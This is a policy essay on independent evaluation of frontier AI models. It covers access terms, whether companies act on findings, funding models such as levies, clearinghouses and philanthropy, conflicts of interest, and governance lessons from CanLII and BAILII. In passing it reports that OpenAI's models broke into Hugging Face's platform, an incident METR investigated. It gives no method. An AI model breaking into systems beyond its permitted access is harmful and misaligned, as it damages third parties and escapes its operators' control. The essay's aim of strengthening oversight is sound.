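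Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can be right to brief an evaluator and still send it a document he was not allowed to share. Without the investigation's findings or the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here. But the case may still lead other engineers who are cautious to give evaluators shorter answers.

The letter's fourth condition protects evaluators, so it would not help employees who speak with them. California's law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients. A company can fill this gap in a written access agreement by listing the subjects employees may discuss with evaluators and promising not to discipline anyone who keeps to them.

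### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A company can give evaluators access to its models, let them publish their findings and then do nothing about them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the first broad attempt to find out how often this happens. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as adverse results that might pose a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

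For each of the 179, they looked for a public response from the company. It had to be specific, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, in proportion to the risk, and explicitly linked to the finding. They found none for 154:

154 ÷ 179 = 86%

Governments did little better. The researchers traced 40 of the 211 adverse findings into policy, and only one of those led to binding action.

The 86% may overstate inaction, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the people who reported it, would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share they ignored would be 43%. Casper also signed the open letter and co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so he already favoured stronger outside evaluation. But companies could easily refute the finding by publishing what they changed, and customers cannot tell a quiet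 fix from no fix.

The study recommends formal procedures for response and follow-up, like those in drug regulation and finance. An evaluator can obtain a modest version of these through a contract that sets a deadline for the company to respond publicly to each serious finding and gives the evaluator a second period of access to check the fix.

### Who gets left out

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their embedded evaluators from a small group of organisations they already know. Almost everyone else has less access. None of the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented access to the internals of private models or to unreleased versions, so the researchers made their discoveries after the developers had decided to release.

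Money explains only part of this. One study of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for it, but researchers in Barcelona designed the test and analysed the results. According to the published records, Canada never ran a model in the three international testing exercises either. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

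In the 2025 exercise on agents, automated marking was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili speakers were well placed to notice bad marking, but Kenya's institute did not control the marking software. The records are not enough to establish that this division of work caused the errors, but it must have made them harder to catch.

Two projects achieved what the study calls high independence without large budgets. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to rent powerful processors for a total of about 20 hours, and a South African team studying sentiment in local languages used its universities' own machines plus some rented time. The study defines independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so groups with their own computers could be expected to score well.

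All twelve projects depended on grants, credits or collaborations that would end. IrokoBench, a test of African languages, drew on five short-term sources of computing. If each had an 80% chance of renewal, independently of the others, the chance of keeping all five for another round would be:

0.8⁵ = 33%

A test suite published by such a project remains available, but when a new model comes out six months later, the team may have no credits left to test it and its members may have taken other jobs. Unpublished practical knowledge, such as which translations the automated marker scores wrongly, is also lost. None of the twelve had all three of dedicated computers, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate.

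Adan and colleagues ask developers and cloud companies for renewable access over several years, including access to model internals when an evaluation requires it. Joint exercises could also let each participant use the models directly and lead at least one part of the work. With renewable access, a researcher in Kampala could repeat her tests on the next model without applying again to five companies, though she still wouldn't be working inside OpenAI's offices.

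### What an access agreement should contain

The best time to negotiate access is before the evaluator has seen anything, when either side can still withdraw without a dispute over what the evaluator has learned. A company's threat to end the work is stronger if the company also pays for it.

Redaction will probably be the hardest term to agree on, because a developer will not promise to publish its training methods and an evaluator should not give up her right to explain a conclusion. They could agree to let a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, read the unredacted report and publish one paragraph on whether the evidence supports it. The developer's rivals would learn nothing from that paragraph, and readers would no longer have to rely on a single organisation's judgment.

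| Term | What to write down | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models, records and staff the evaluator may consult, who chooses the questions, and a promise not to discipline employees who answer them | The company refuses more requests each month, or employees will speak only with a manager present |
| Duration | A start date well before release, a minimum number of working days, and a return visit to check repairs | The company releases the model before the evaluator has finished |
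| Publication | The evaluator's final say over the text, a date for publishing it, and a date for the company's public reply | The report is late, or serious findings pass the deadline without a reply |
| Redaction | The permitted reasons, a time limit such as the EU code's 30 business days, and the right to say what kind of evidence is missing | A conclusion rests mainly on evidence that only the company and one evaluator have seen |
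| Withdrawal | Notice from whichever side leaves, a public statement that the work has ended, and the right to publish what is finished | A company disappears from a series of reports without explanation |

An evaluator will notice some of these signs only if she logs every request, with the date, the answer and the reason for any refusal. Suppose a company grants 45 of 50 requests in the first month and 20 of 50 in the third. Each refusal may have sounded reasonable at the time, but she can see from the log that the company now grants fewer than half as many requests as it did at first.

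## Funding evaluators without making them depend on AI companies

An evaluator can refuse an AI company's money and still depend on the company for models, computing credits and permission to publish. A founder therefore has to consider more than payments when judging whether an evaluator is independent.

### Who pays for evaluation now

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card.

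The same few outside organisations kept appearing on different developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. Some overlap would arise even if funders picked evaluators at random, but the study found the real pattern significantly more concentrated than a random one.

The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers also write the system cards themselves, and they have no duty to cite a university that tests a model uninvited and finds a fault, so the internal share across the whole field may be lower than 68%. Funding may be concentrated simply because few foundations care about the subject. The concentration is still a risk to evaluators, since funders who share an outlook may lose interest at the same time.

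Transluce, a non-profit, is one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These donations were unrestricted, and neither company itself gave anything.

The combined 38% includes only donations from people who worked for a developer when they gave. It would exclude a donation from an engineer who left Anthropic in March and gave in April, or from an early investor, so the share of Transluce's money that originally came from AI companies could be higher.

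Transluce refuses any gift that would give the donor editorial control. But donations from an AI company's employees can make it dependent on the company even if no donor interferes. Suppose a damaging report halved the value of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic's employees then halved their donations. Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue, even though nobody meant to punish it.

Transluce's policy allows it to sell evaluations to developers, but it had not done so by November 3, 2026. If it does, it will disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same, including when the developer shows the results to a regulator. Transluce bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers.

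Transluce also has to disclose, with each set of findings, whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have funded Transluce. A report on OpenAI should therefore mention the money from Anthropic's staff. This rule will soon matter, because Transluce announced a six-week pilot inside OpenAI ten days after updating the policy (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

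METR has a stricter rule on donations. It refuses payment from AI companies and also cannot accept gifts made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. Its donors include foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

However, METR does accept free use of models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI for its inquiry into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform. The example budget for an evaluation suite allows the same amount for a year of model runs. METR also ran the inquiry with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

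METR turned down payment but still did not control publication. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

### The criticism of shared funders and staff

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the problem extends beyond individual gifts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he examined the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which published September's open letter on embedded evaluators. He describes a circuit in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk.

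One of Bak-Coleman's examples is the head of Guidelight, a member of the forum, who had previously advised OpenAI and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. He asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were charities funded by oil money. He uses a test from METR's own policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

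People involved in the forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, but he was not satisfied. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he notes that the standard's employment question covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still truthfully answer "No". By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

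Bak-Coleman also points to Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it. But a competitor's financial control over an evaluator would not in itself break the standard's rule on control. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any such control.

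*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people in the White House and some AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson responded that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

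Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that the connections exist, though he says he used AI extensively to assemble his diagram of them and asks readers to report errors. It does not show that any connection led an evaluator to soften a finding, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic's own public report left out. But his argument about trust doesn't require proof of bias, because a report is much less useful if half its readers discount it.

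The small talent pool is a good reason to let former employees of AI companies work on evaluations, but it doesn't justify leaving out where they used to work. AEF-1 could include questions about employment in the previous four years and about job offers. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology offer a model for the harder cases. When they write medical guidelines, an expert with a relevant commercial tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

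### Six ways to pay

| Method | Who collects the money | Who allocates it | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The evaluator, from the developer | The developer | The developer | Evaluators want repeat business |
| Philanthropy | Evaluators and grant-making funds | Donors | The evaluator, if the developer admits it | Grants end, and donors may hold AI shares |
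| Government budget | The tax authorities | The legislature and an agency | The agency | A new government can change the mission |
| Voluntary industry fund | An independent non-profit | The fund | The fund | Companies can leave |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, from companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies can decline to join |
| Compulsory fund | An administrator with legal powers | The administrator | A separate committee | It needs new laws and institutions |

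### Direct payment, with disclosure

In the simplest arrangement, which needs no new institution, a developer picks an evaluator, signs a contract with it, and pays it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or credits, and some decline. Payment does not depend on the results.

That last promise removes the crudest kind of pressure but leaves the hope of being hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 for each assessment and does four a year for the same client. If a harsh report raises her chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%, it costs her on average:

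(0.4 − 0.1) × 4 × $500,000 = $600,000 a year

Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud.

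Disclosure helps readers allow for such incentives, but the contract may restrict it. Under OpenAI's published sample terms, the agreement's terms are confidential, and the evaluator needs written approval before publishing research from the work. An evaluator with a policy like Transluce's should get permission, before signing, to disclose the fee and the publication terms.

Compulsory audits alone do not solve the problem. The Illinois law requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). This will stop developers from going without an auditor, but they can still look for a lenient one.

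### Philanthropy

Evaluators can apply to foundations or individuals for philanthropic funding. The donors decide how much to give, but the evaluators mostly decide what to study. In scoring African projects, Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money that the evaluator controls for the duration of the grant, but they treat a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

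Foundations are also less exposed than agencies to a change of government, and a developer that dislikes a report cannot cancel the grant. However, a foundation's money may still come from people with a financial interest in AI companies. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that it accepts money from philanthropists but not from corporations. This rule excludes money from developers, but not from philanthropists who own shares in them.

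Evaluators can have the same exposure through their savings. Epoch AI, which produced the FrontierMath problems, invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says gains give it more money for its mission. An index fund would be hard to object to, but an evaluator that holds AI stocks directly could lose money if its findings alarm investors.

Governments can also free ride on philanthropy. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force to run tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office. The tests were meant to be ready before the Office gained new enforcement powers in August. The donors met an urgent need, but a regulator will need such tests again for next year's models, and a six-month grant does not pay for that.

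### Government budgets

Governments can pay for evaluation out of taxes. Developers can't refuse to pay these, and users don't need to contribute individually. The legislature sets a budget, and an agency decides how to spend it and either tests models itself or hires somebody else to test them.

In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British figure was start-up money and the American one was for a single year, so they are not directly comparable, and neither is a current budget. At $2.8 million each, $10 million would pay for fewer than four of the example evaluation suites.

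CAISI is also a good example of political risk. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and redirected it towards national security and American competitiveness. Its staff still worked on the same subject, but different people now decided what counted as success.

A government may also keep its results secret. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were facing a lawsuit in September 2026 amid complaints that they had revealed very little about how they test frontier models.

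The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded research centre at the Department of Commerce. This would put some distance between the evaluators and the agency, because a private organisation runs such a centre under a long-term agreement and is supposed to give the agency objective advice.

This would make it easier to hire engineers, but would not guarantee funding. MITRE runs the CVE list through a centre of the same type, and that list came within hours of losing its funding. The proposed laboratory would also support export promotion and American leadership in AI, which would put it in an awkward position if it had to announce that an American model is dangerous.

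### A fund that companies join voluntarily

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund:

1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, brings the founding members together and provides the first money.
2. Each company contributes a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%.
3. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
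4. The fund sets the requirements for evaluators, then selects and pays them.
5. An evaluator who works with one company has to move on after a set period.

The largest companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion when they wrote, so each would have paid:

0.05% × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.05% × $100 billion = $50 million

A shared fund would separate an evaluator's income from any one client's opinion of her. But all the companies could still dislike a strict evaluator, and the fund would depend on their payments. If five companies split a cost of $50 million equally, each pays $10 million. If two leave, the remaining three must each pay about $16.7 million or accept a smaller fund, which gives a third company a reason to leave.

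Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms, has some protection against this. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into a trust that it cannot revoke, to fund the board for six years, and the trust holds the contracts with board members. Meta therefore cannot take back money because of one decision. But it has since added more, and the board would eventually have to close if Meta stopped contributing.

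The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a more encouraging case. The US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers fund it jointly, and one committee commissions research while another reviews it. In 2000 a team working for the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis confirmed their main findings. This one result does not prove that the structure always works, but it shows that a body with industry funding can publish findings unwelcome to that industry.

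An article from the Council on Foreign Relations proposes that companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and that only neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested". This distinction is useful, but a test suite is a shared tool that also helps define "safe". Industry could safely pay for the computers, but somebody else should pay the people who decide which dangers to test for.

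### The federal clearinghouse

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed that a new federal body, rather than developers, choose evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) sets out four tasks for the clearinghouse: overseeing auditing firms, accrediting those that meet minimum standards, using industry fees to support new entrants as well as established firms, and assigning auditors to audits. A developer would pay for an audit without knowing in advance which firm would conduct it.

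Garcia and Siegel Singh expect recent Supreme Court rulings to weaken independent agencies. One of these, *Loper Bright*, ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They therefore want the government to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself. But officials could still put pressure on the clearinghouse, and they could influence every audit by accrediting only friendly firms.

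The fee would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. States could give developers a reason to join. If Illinois accepted audits that the clearinghouse assigned, a company could use one to meet its legal duty and tell customers that it had not picked its own auditor. Without some such advantage, only careful companies would pay the fee.

### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a legal duty to pay for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. One public body would license these organisations, and a separately governed fund administrator would handle the money. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a part in running the fund.

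A law would establish in advance the companies' duty to pay and the means of enforcing it. The administrator would charge each company according to its size and the amount of evaluation its models need. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget, and an outside auditor would check the accounts each year.

The administrator would then divide the money among five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the evaluations themselves.
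- **A protected reserve** pays for repeating disputed tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the first evaluator can block this work.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** pays for training, reusable tests and better access to information.
- **Public reporting** pays for combining the findings and publishing them.
- **Administration** pays for assigning work, security and appeals.

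An evaluator bids for an assignment by submitting a plan for the test. A committee rejects bidders that lack the necessary skill or security before comparing prices. The company can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or isn't qualified, but it can't name a replacement. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work. The evaluator earns no more for a favourable report or for finding extra faults.

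The last rule is sensible because an evaluator paid for each fault it reports would have a reason to report trivial ones. The protected reserve lets another team check a suspicious result without asking the company for more money.

The plan does less for shared infrastructure. It would fund reusable methods through time-limited grants, but an evaluation suite needs new items every year. A sixth account for maintaining suites and software would fix this. Most of the bodies the plan requires do not exist yet. Kalkar and her co-author Rumman Chowdhury also work at Humane Intelligence, which might seek assignments under such a scheme.

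The precedents support different parts of the plan. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of their products, but the FDA decides whether to approve them. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for an outside review and can appoint the reviewer itself.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Those companies must fund the board, but each still chooses and pays its own auditor. The board's example therefore supports requiring companies to fund a supervisor, but it doesn't show how to assign examiners.

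Industry funding also does not protect an institution from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The provision did not become law, but Congress can end any fee it created.

### A levy on the Canadian pattern

CanLII's funders first agree on a total, then divide it among the people who have to pay, based on the number of lawyers. An AI evaluation institution could be funded the same way, with the division based on developers' revenue instead.

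Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion. If they continued at that rate for a year, their combined revenue would be:

($17 billion + $10 billion) × 4 = $108 billion

A charge of 0.01%, or one dollar in every $10,000, would raise:

$108 billion × 0.0001 = $10.8 million

Anthropic would pay $6.8 million of this and OpenAI $4 million. However, Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners such as cloud companies, while OpenAI leaves out the partner's share. If a customer paid a partner $100 and the partner kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $80, so Anthropic would owe 25% more for an identical sale. The law would have to use one definition of revenue for every company.

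A large investigation would cost roughly $508,000, so $10.8 million would pay for about 21 of them. This estimate combines figures from two separate projects. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which would cost about $108,000 at $200,000 a year per person, including overheads. The Hugging Face inquiry used computing worth $400,000.

| Use | Per year |
|---|---|
| One evaluation suite, with frequent replacement of items | $2.8 million |
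| Computers for studying one open model with a trillion weights | $0.42 million |
| Twelve investigations at $508,000 | $6.1 million |
| Administration and reserves | $1.48 million |
| **Total** | **$10.8 million** |

Evaluators who could work for an AI company may cost far more than $200,000 each. At $500,000 each, the same money would pay for nine investigations instead of twelve.

A fixed percentage would make this budget rise and fall with the companies' revenue. If revenue dropped by a third, a 0.01% charge would raise only $7.2 million, although the models would need just as much testing. Under the Canadian approach, the institution would still receive $10.8 million, and the charge would rise to 0.015%.

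With only two payers, the institution would depend too heavily on each. If Anthropic refused to pay and went to court, the institution would have only 37% of its income during the case, a smaller share than AustLII would have had left in 2024 without its largest contributor. Including Google and Meta would spread the risk, but they earn most of their money from advertising, and it would be hard to work out how much comes from AI. Koivula and Tlaie's charge on capital spending avoids that problem, though companies would then argue about which data centres were for AI.

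### Paying to be examined

One dollar in every $10,000 would be negligible for any of these companies. English lawyers could just as easily afford the £1.50 each that would keep BAILII running. The harder problem is that developers would be paying to be examined, whereas Canadian lawyers pay for a service they use.

CanLII's budget is set by the federation of those who pay for it. This works because lawyers rely on CanLII to find judgments, so they have a reason to want it well funded. AI developers, however, may prefer an understaffed evaluator. If they set its budget, they could weaken it by approving slightly too little each year, without ever refusing to pay. An AI levy should collect money the way the Canadians do, but a public body should decide how much to collect.

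Lawyers also can't practise without paying their fees. AI developers can release a model in most places today without outside testing, so a fee would buy them nothing they need. Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA has approved it, so they have a reason to pay for enough reviewers to decide quickly. But the fees also give them some influence, because Congress has to renew them every five years and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry beforehand.

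Customers could make developers want an examination even without a law. Fortune (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who now runs an institute promoting AI audits, thinks large businesses might demand audits of the models they buy, insurers might require them before selling a policy, and investors might press for them too. Developers would then pay for examinations, as lawyers pay for CanLII, because they could not do business as well without them.

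That demand is still weak. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports panellists' view that companies are not yet asking for enough independent checks and that investors hesitate to back the firms that would do them. AI is also particularly difficult for insurers because, as Koivula and Tlaie note, one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, whereas car accidents are mostly local and separate.

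Until a levy exists, a new institution will probably have to rely on grants. It can ask foundations for three-year commitments to core costs, publish the share of its income that comes from people with money in AI companies, and cap the share that comes from employees of any one developer. Under a 10% cap, for instance, Transluce could have kept all its 2025 donations from OpenAI's staff but would have had to replace most of those from Anthropic's.

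Credits need a separate solution, because few donors will want to give $400,000 that goes straight to OpenAI. Each developer could give a year's credits in January to a neutral body, with no right to take them back, for it to distribute to evaluators. Developers would still subsidise the work, but OpenAI could not end an inquiry in June by cutting off the investigators' credits.

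## Governing the institution and preparing for the loss of money or staff

An evaluator with independent funding can still close because one person leaves, as Mali's free legal service did when its only intern finished. Lexum's handbook describes a similar risk at IndiaKanoon, a popular free law site that one software engineer ran alone. Before testing its first model, an evaluation institution should settle who controls it, what others may copy and who takes over if it fails.

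The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure (POSI) are a useful checklist for this. They are commitments for organisations that run shared services for research. The first version appeared in 2015, and the organisations that have adopted them released version 2.0 in October 2025. POSI (2025) lists 20 commitments, and these matter most to an evaluator:

| Commitment | What it prevents | What to write down |
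|---|---|---|
| A board drawn from the community, under published rules | One funder or founder taking control | Who appoints each director, and for how long |
| No lobbying for its own position | An operator using the law to shut out rivals | It may campaign for compulsory testing, but not for compulsory use of its own suite |
| Regular review of its purpose | An institution outliving its usefulness | The date of the next review |
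| A "living will" | A closure with nobody ready to take over | What a successor must be like, and what it receives |
| Temporary money only for temporary work | Permanent staff losing their pay when a grant ends | Which income pays for core staff |
| A surplus and a reserve | Closure after one bad year | The minimum reserve, and who may spend it |
| Income from services, not data | A paywall around the results | What the operator may sell |
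| Succession planning for key people | A service ending when one person leaves | A second person for every essential task |
| Open licences and deposited copies | Users losing everything if the operator closes | Where the copies are |

These principles come from the experience of people who run such services, so they are more useful as questions to ask than as proof of what works. POSI's *Comparison between version 1.1 and 2.0* (2025) explains that the adopters dropped the principle that staff should have direct incentives to close a service nobody needs, because they knew of no example of it.

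Version 2.0 adds succession planning. An operator can test its plan once a quarter by having a second person do each essential task from the written instructions while the usual person is away. SAFLII's interns relied on such instructions during its funding crisis.

### Legal form, the board and the rules

A founder could set up the institution inside a university, as a charity or as a company. CanLII's history shows why ownership of the software matters as much as legal form. In 2013, when Lexum owned the software and was still a separate company, CanLII wanted to let outside programmers use its data. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (Wallace and Rehaag, 2025) reports that CanLII's president said this required a commercial agreement with Lexum, so progress depended partly on what CanLII could pay. The programmers got descriptions of the cases but not the full text. The law societies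 later financed CanLII's purchase of Lexum. Wallace and Rehaag estimate from the societies' accounts that it cost about C$4 million.

An evaluation institution should be a non-profit that owns its test items and either owns its software or holds it under an open licence. If a university houses it, a contract should allow the institution to leave with its test items and software. Its constitution should require that, if it closes, any remaining assets go to another non-profit with the same purpose, so that nobody can profit from the closure.

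POSI's advice on boards needs some adjustment for AI evaluation. It recommends letting any relevant group take part in governance, which would include AI developers, but September's open letter on embedded evaluators called for developers not to govern the people who examine them. The institution can give developers an advisory committee, publish the committee's advice, and reserve board votes for people such as academics, auditors and representatives of patients or consumers.

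The board should also stay out of daily work. In Burkina Faso, the team behind the free legal site JuriBurkina had to wait for council meetings to change anything. The site also suffered when someone who doubted its value replaced a highly dedicated supporter. An AI evaluation institute can avoid both problems by letting staff choose the tests and replacing only a third of its board members at a time.

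The rules that protect the institution's independence should be harder to change than its other rules. Suppose the board has nine members and no funder may appoint more than two. Five votes could approve a budget, while changing the ban on control by developers, the right to publish or the conditions for a successor could require seven votes and 90 days' public notice. Appointees of at least four funders would then have to agree before the institution could give up its independence.

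### When a government takes over the work

A free service can also lose its users to a government site that duplicates it, as Indonesia's Legalitas did. Legalitas then looked for something the government site did not offer, such as local authorities' regulations. Its project manager was still the only person keeping it running.

England and Wales handled a similar change better. In 2019 Natalie Byrom of the Legal Education Foundation, a charity, recommended that the government publish judgments free, comprehensively and in a form computers could process. In June 2021 the Ministry of Justice announced in *Boost for open justice as court judgments get new home* that the National Archives would publish them. The Archives already published legislation and had a legal duty to preserve court records. The Transparency Project notes in *Plan for publication of judgments by The National Archives*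 that this duty dated from 1958, which made it surprising that the Archives had taken so long.

The new service, Find Case Law, opened on April 19, 2022, with about 50,000 judgments from BAILII, going back to 2003. Hoadley, Conroy and Nemsic (2023) recall in *Mission Possible! Free Access to Case Law and The National Archives* that developers had started building it only 13 weeks earlier. On the first day, a legal journalist could not find two of the Supreme Court's most famous recent decisions.

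BAILII kept its whole collection, including the law of Scotland, Northern Ireland and Ireland, which the new service did not cover. The Archives also promised to supply BAILII with every judgment they published. But BAILII lost a Ministry of Justice contract worth £50,000 a year, more than a fifth of its costs (BAILII, 2021). It has since asked readers for £25 each to mark its 25th anniversary. Replacing the contract would take 2,000 such donations every year.

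Judges had been sending their decisions straight to publishers, and BAILII told readers of *Counsel*, a barristers' magazine, that it hoped this would continue. BAILII now publishes judgments from England and Wales under a licence from the Archives, so it depends on the government for permission to publish new ones, even though it supplied the government's first 50,000.

The change improved access for people who want to study thousands of judgments at once, but with conditions. BAILII forbids bulk downloading. The Law Society of Ireland's *Free online depository of 50,000 England-and-Wales judgments* (2021) said that AI tools and researchers would be able to scan the new archive. Doing so requires permission. The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0* lets anyone republish judgments, even commercially, as long as they remove any that the Archives later withdraws. But text mining,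 training AI and indexing by search engines all need a separate licence. Applying is free, and The National Archives' *How to get permission* describes a form with 29 questions that applicants must complete in one sitting.

A government might adopt a successful evaluation suite in the same way. The operator would probably welcome that, as BAILII did, but it should negotiate while the government still needs its help. It could ask for continued access to new test items, a year's notice before any contract ends, and the right to keep publishing its own results.

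### Whether a free service may forbid copying

In Canada, CanLII lets people read, copy and print its documents for free but forbids bulk downloads. In November 2024 it sued Caseway, a Vancouver start-up that sells subscriptions to an AI legal research assistant. CanLII's *Notice of Civil Claim* (2024) alleges that Caseway copied 3.5 million records, over 120 gigabytes, and left them on an open server.

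CanLII and its defenders had three main arguments for the restriction:

- **Work.** CanLII collects material from more than 383 sources, corrects it, adds links and summaries, and conceals identities where necessary. Wenner (2024), in *The Caseway lawsuit*, argues that companies that profit from this labour without paying could undermine the free service. He was an executive at another case-law database, so he had an interest in the outcome.
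- **Privacy.** In 2014 a Romanian website copied judgments from CanLII, opened them to search engines and charged embarrassed people to have them removed.
- **Permission.** CanLII got the judgments from courts. In 2021 staff of CanLII and Lexum wrote that they "never believed we had clear permission" to hand them on in bulk (as Beauchamp-Tremblay, Lemyre and colleagues (2021) put it in *Comments on the New CJC Guidelines on Bulk Access to Court Information*).

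Caseway denied the central allegation. Its chief executive, Alistair Vigier, told Mach (2024), in *CanLII sues AI legal assistant Caseway AI for copyright infringement*, that the company used only the original decisions published by the courts, which nobody owns. In an article that Practice Source reposted as *Alistair Vigier, the CEO of Caseway Defends His Company*, he added that taxpayers had paid for those decisions and that organising them did not entitle CanLII to act as a gatekeeper.

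Colin Lachance, who used to run CanLII, thought the institute was right to claim copyright in its collection as a whole. But he sympathised with Caseway, because a newcomer without agreements with the courts had no other way to get case law in bulk. He wanted CanLII to become a clearing house for bulk case law.

Wallace and Rehaag make a more damaging criticism. Lexum trained AI on CanLII's collection and in 2018 invited outside organisations to try the resulting AI on their own data, so privacy and the courts' permission cannot fully explain why others could not use the collection. Wallace and Rehaag have a stake in the argument because they built an open alternative, but they also know from experience how difficult that is. Their alternative offers about 116,000 decisions and 5,000 statutes, roughly 3.5% of the number of records in CanLII's claim.

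The parties settled in March 2026 on confidential terms, as So (2026) reports in *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*. No court ruled on the allegations, so other free services cannot rely on the case as precedent.

CanLII had good reasons to stop anonymous users from copying everything, but much weaker reasons to refuse every commercial applicant. It told applicants to go to the original sources, which is consistent with the Montreal Declaration but of little help to a small company that would have to approach hundreds of sources. A 2022 trial in British Columbia suggests a better arrangement. National Magazine's *The right to access court data* describes how participants would receive decisions in bulk through CanLII's systems, provided they did not republish the decisions and deleted them afterwards.

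A ban on copying also makes a collection harder to rescue. People could save Papers with Code's data because its licence allowed copying. CanLII's terms forbid readers from making a full backup copy. Any operator that bans copying in this way should deposit a complete copy with another institution.

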